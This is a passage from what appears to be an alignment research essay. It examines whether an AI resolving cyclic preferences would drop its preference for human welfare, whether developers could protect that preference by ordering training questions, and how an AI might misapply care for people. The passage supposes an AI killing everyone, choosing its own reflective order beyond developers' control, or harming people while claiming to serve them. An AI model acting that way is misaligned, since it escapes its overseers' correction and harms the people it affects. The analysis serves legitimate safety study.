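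Other rules can produce very different results. An AI that examined all k cycles together could break every one of them by dropping H≻X, while keeping it would require dropping at least k other preferences. If the AI wanted to drop as few preferences as possible, it would drop H≻X whenever k was at least 2. If it wanted to give up as little total strength as possible, it would keep H≻X only if that link was stronger than the weakest other links of all the cycles combined. A pro-human preference with a margin of 990 would survive ten cycles whose weakest other links each had a margin of 1.

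To conclude that an AI will drop its preference for human welfare, one would have to show that the preference is part of a cycle, that the AI will repair the cycle, and that it will do so by dropping this preference. Coherence arguments address only the second claim. Showing that the preference is weak isn't enough, since that may mean only that sparing people would take few resources.

When an AI makes its preferences consistent, it may drop a weak preference for human welfare simply because two others contradict it, even if that preference takes almost nothing to satisfy. Christiano points out that selection pressure against tiny amounts of kindness is trivial, which is a good reason to think that slight kindness would not make an AI lose out to rivals. Byrnes adds that an AI could become powerful enough to prevent any rivals from arising even if it cared about more than long-term consequences.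 Both points are about competition between AIs, not about how one AI resolves conflicts among its own preferences.

### Whether developers could choose the order

If the order of questions can decide which link an AI drops, developers might try to protect the pro-human link by choosing the order. They would need to know whether the AI sticks to its earlier answers or drops the oldest one in favor of the newest. The table shows the result under each rule.

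| Order in which the AI considers the links | Earlier answers bind | Oldest answer gives way |
|---|---|---|
| H≻X, X≻Y, Y≻H | H≻X≻Y | X≻Y≻H |
| X≻Y, H≻X, Y≻H | H≻X≻Y | Y≻H≻X |
| Y≻H, H≻X, X≻Y | Y≻H≻X | H≻X≻Y |
| X≻Y, Y≻H, H≻X | X≻Y≻H | Y≻H≻X |

Raising the pro-human link, H≻X, first guarantees that it survives if earlier answers bind, but guarantees its loss if the oldest answer gives way. Raising it second protects it under both rules. With several cycles, developers could get the same protection by raising one link from each cycle, then H≻X, and then the remaining links. But no order makes H the favorite plan under both rules, because Y≻H has to come last if earlier answers bind and first if the oldest answer gives way. Developers who didn't know the rule could therefore preserve the pro-human preference but couldn't ensure that H became the favorite plan, so people might still go unprotected.

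They would also have to find every cycle that contains H≻X. If they could do that, they might do better to train the cycles away before the AI began to reflect.

Developers have more control over training than over anything the AI does afterwards, but researchers have yet to test how much the order of questions matters in training, and what the training rewards may matter more. One argument against lasting kindness, which Christiano finds compelling, is that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were not very smart, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a significant liability. Avoiding such cases seems a more dependable safeguard than ordering the questions carefully.

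Byrnes expects developers to influence an AI more directly than evolution influenced humans. Evolution shaped people's innate drives, and those drives then shaped what people wanted. Byrnes thinks programmers will be able to write an AI's innate drives themselves, as a reward function. But he thinks nobody yet knows how to write one so that the AI won't try to kill everyone. Until someone does, an AI may have no preference for human welfare that a well-chosen order could protect.

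Once an AI reflects on its own, it can choose the order. If it sees that different orders lead to different rankings, it can pick the order whose ranking it likes best, much like the advisor who steered the leader's ranking. Its preferences about its own preferences would then decide the outcome. Developers could try to give it a wish to remain an AI that cares about people. That wish might influence the order it chose, but the wish would also have to survive reflection.

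### What the preference would be for

Even if the AI still ranked H above X after all this, its idea of leaving the Earth to people might differ from theirs. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humans, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AIs the right goals.

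Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways in which an AI could try to give free people what they want and still harm them. It might grant every wish within a small budget until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count nearly all life forms equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They also expect an AI's other preferences to distort its preference for giving people what they want, much as people who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive.

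Habryka doubts that an AI's concern would stay attached to the people who happen to exist. He thinks that after enough reflection, he himself might not favor beings already alive over others who could exist instead. He gives the very speculative example of an AI built from a language model, which might prefer minds better than people at producing internet text. Christiano treats Habryka's view as a claim about what reflection does to minds in general, including human ones. He doesn't believe that people would abandon 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had enough time to think.

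Christiano argues against Soares that this kind of caring is a less narrow target than it sounds. Someone who wants to help a weaker species, and finds that its members hate the help, will normally try something else. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they don't want to die, and not kill them. Soares worries that creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent might welcome each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Christiano replies that an AI can avoid killing everyone without working out what people would want after ideal reflection.

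He is probably right that avoiding mass killing is much easier than giving people a good future. But Soares's worry still applies to the people who survive, and it closely resembles a money pump with humans in the place of the prize-winner. Suppose an AI kept its preference for human welfare and offered someone a series of new ways of life, each of which she preferred to the last. If her preferences formed a cycle, the life she ended up with would depend on where she started and when the AI stopped making offers. Even if the AI asked for her consent at every step, it would still need a method for deciding which of her preferences should give way.
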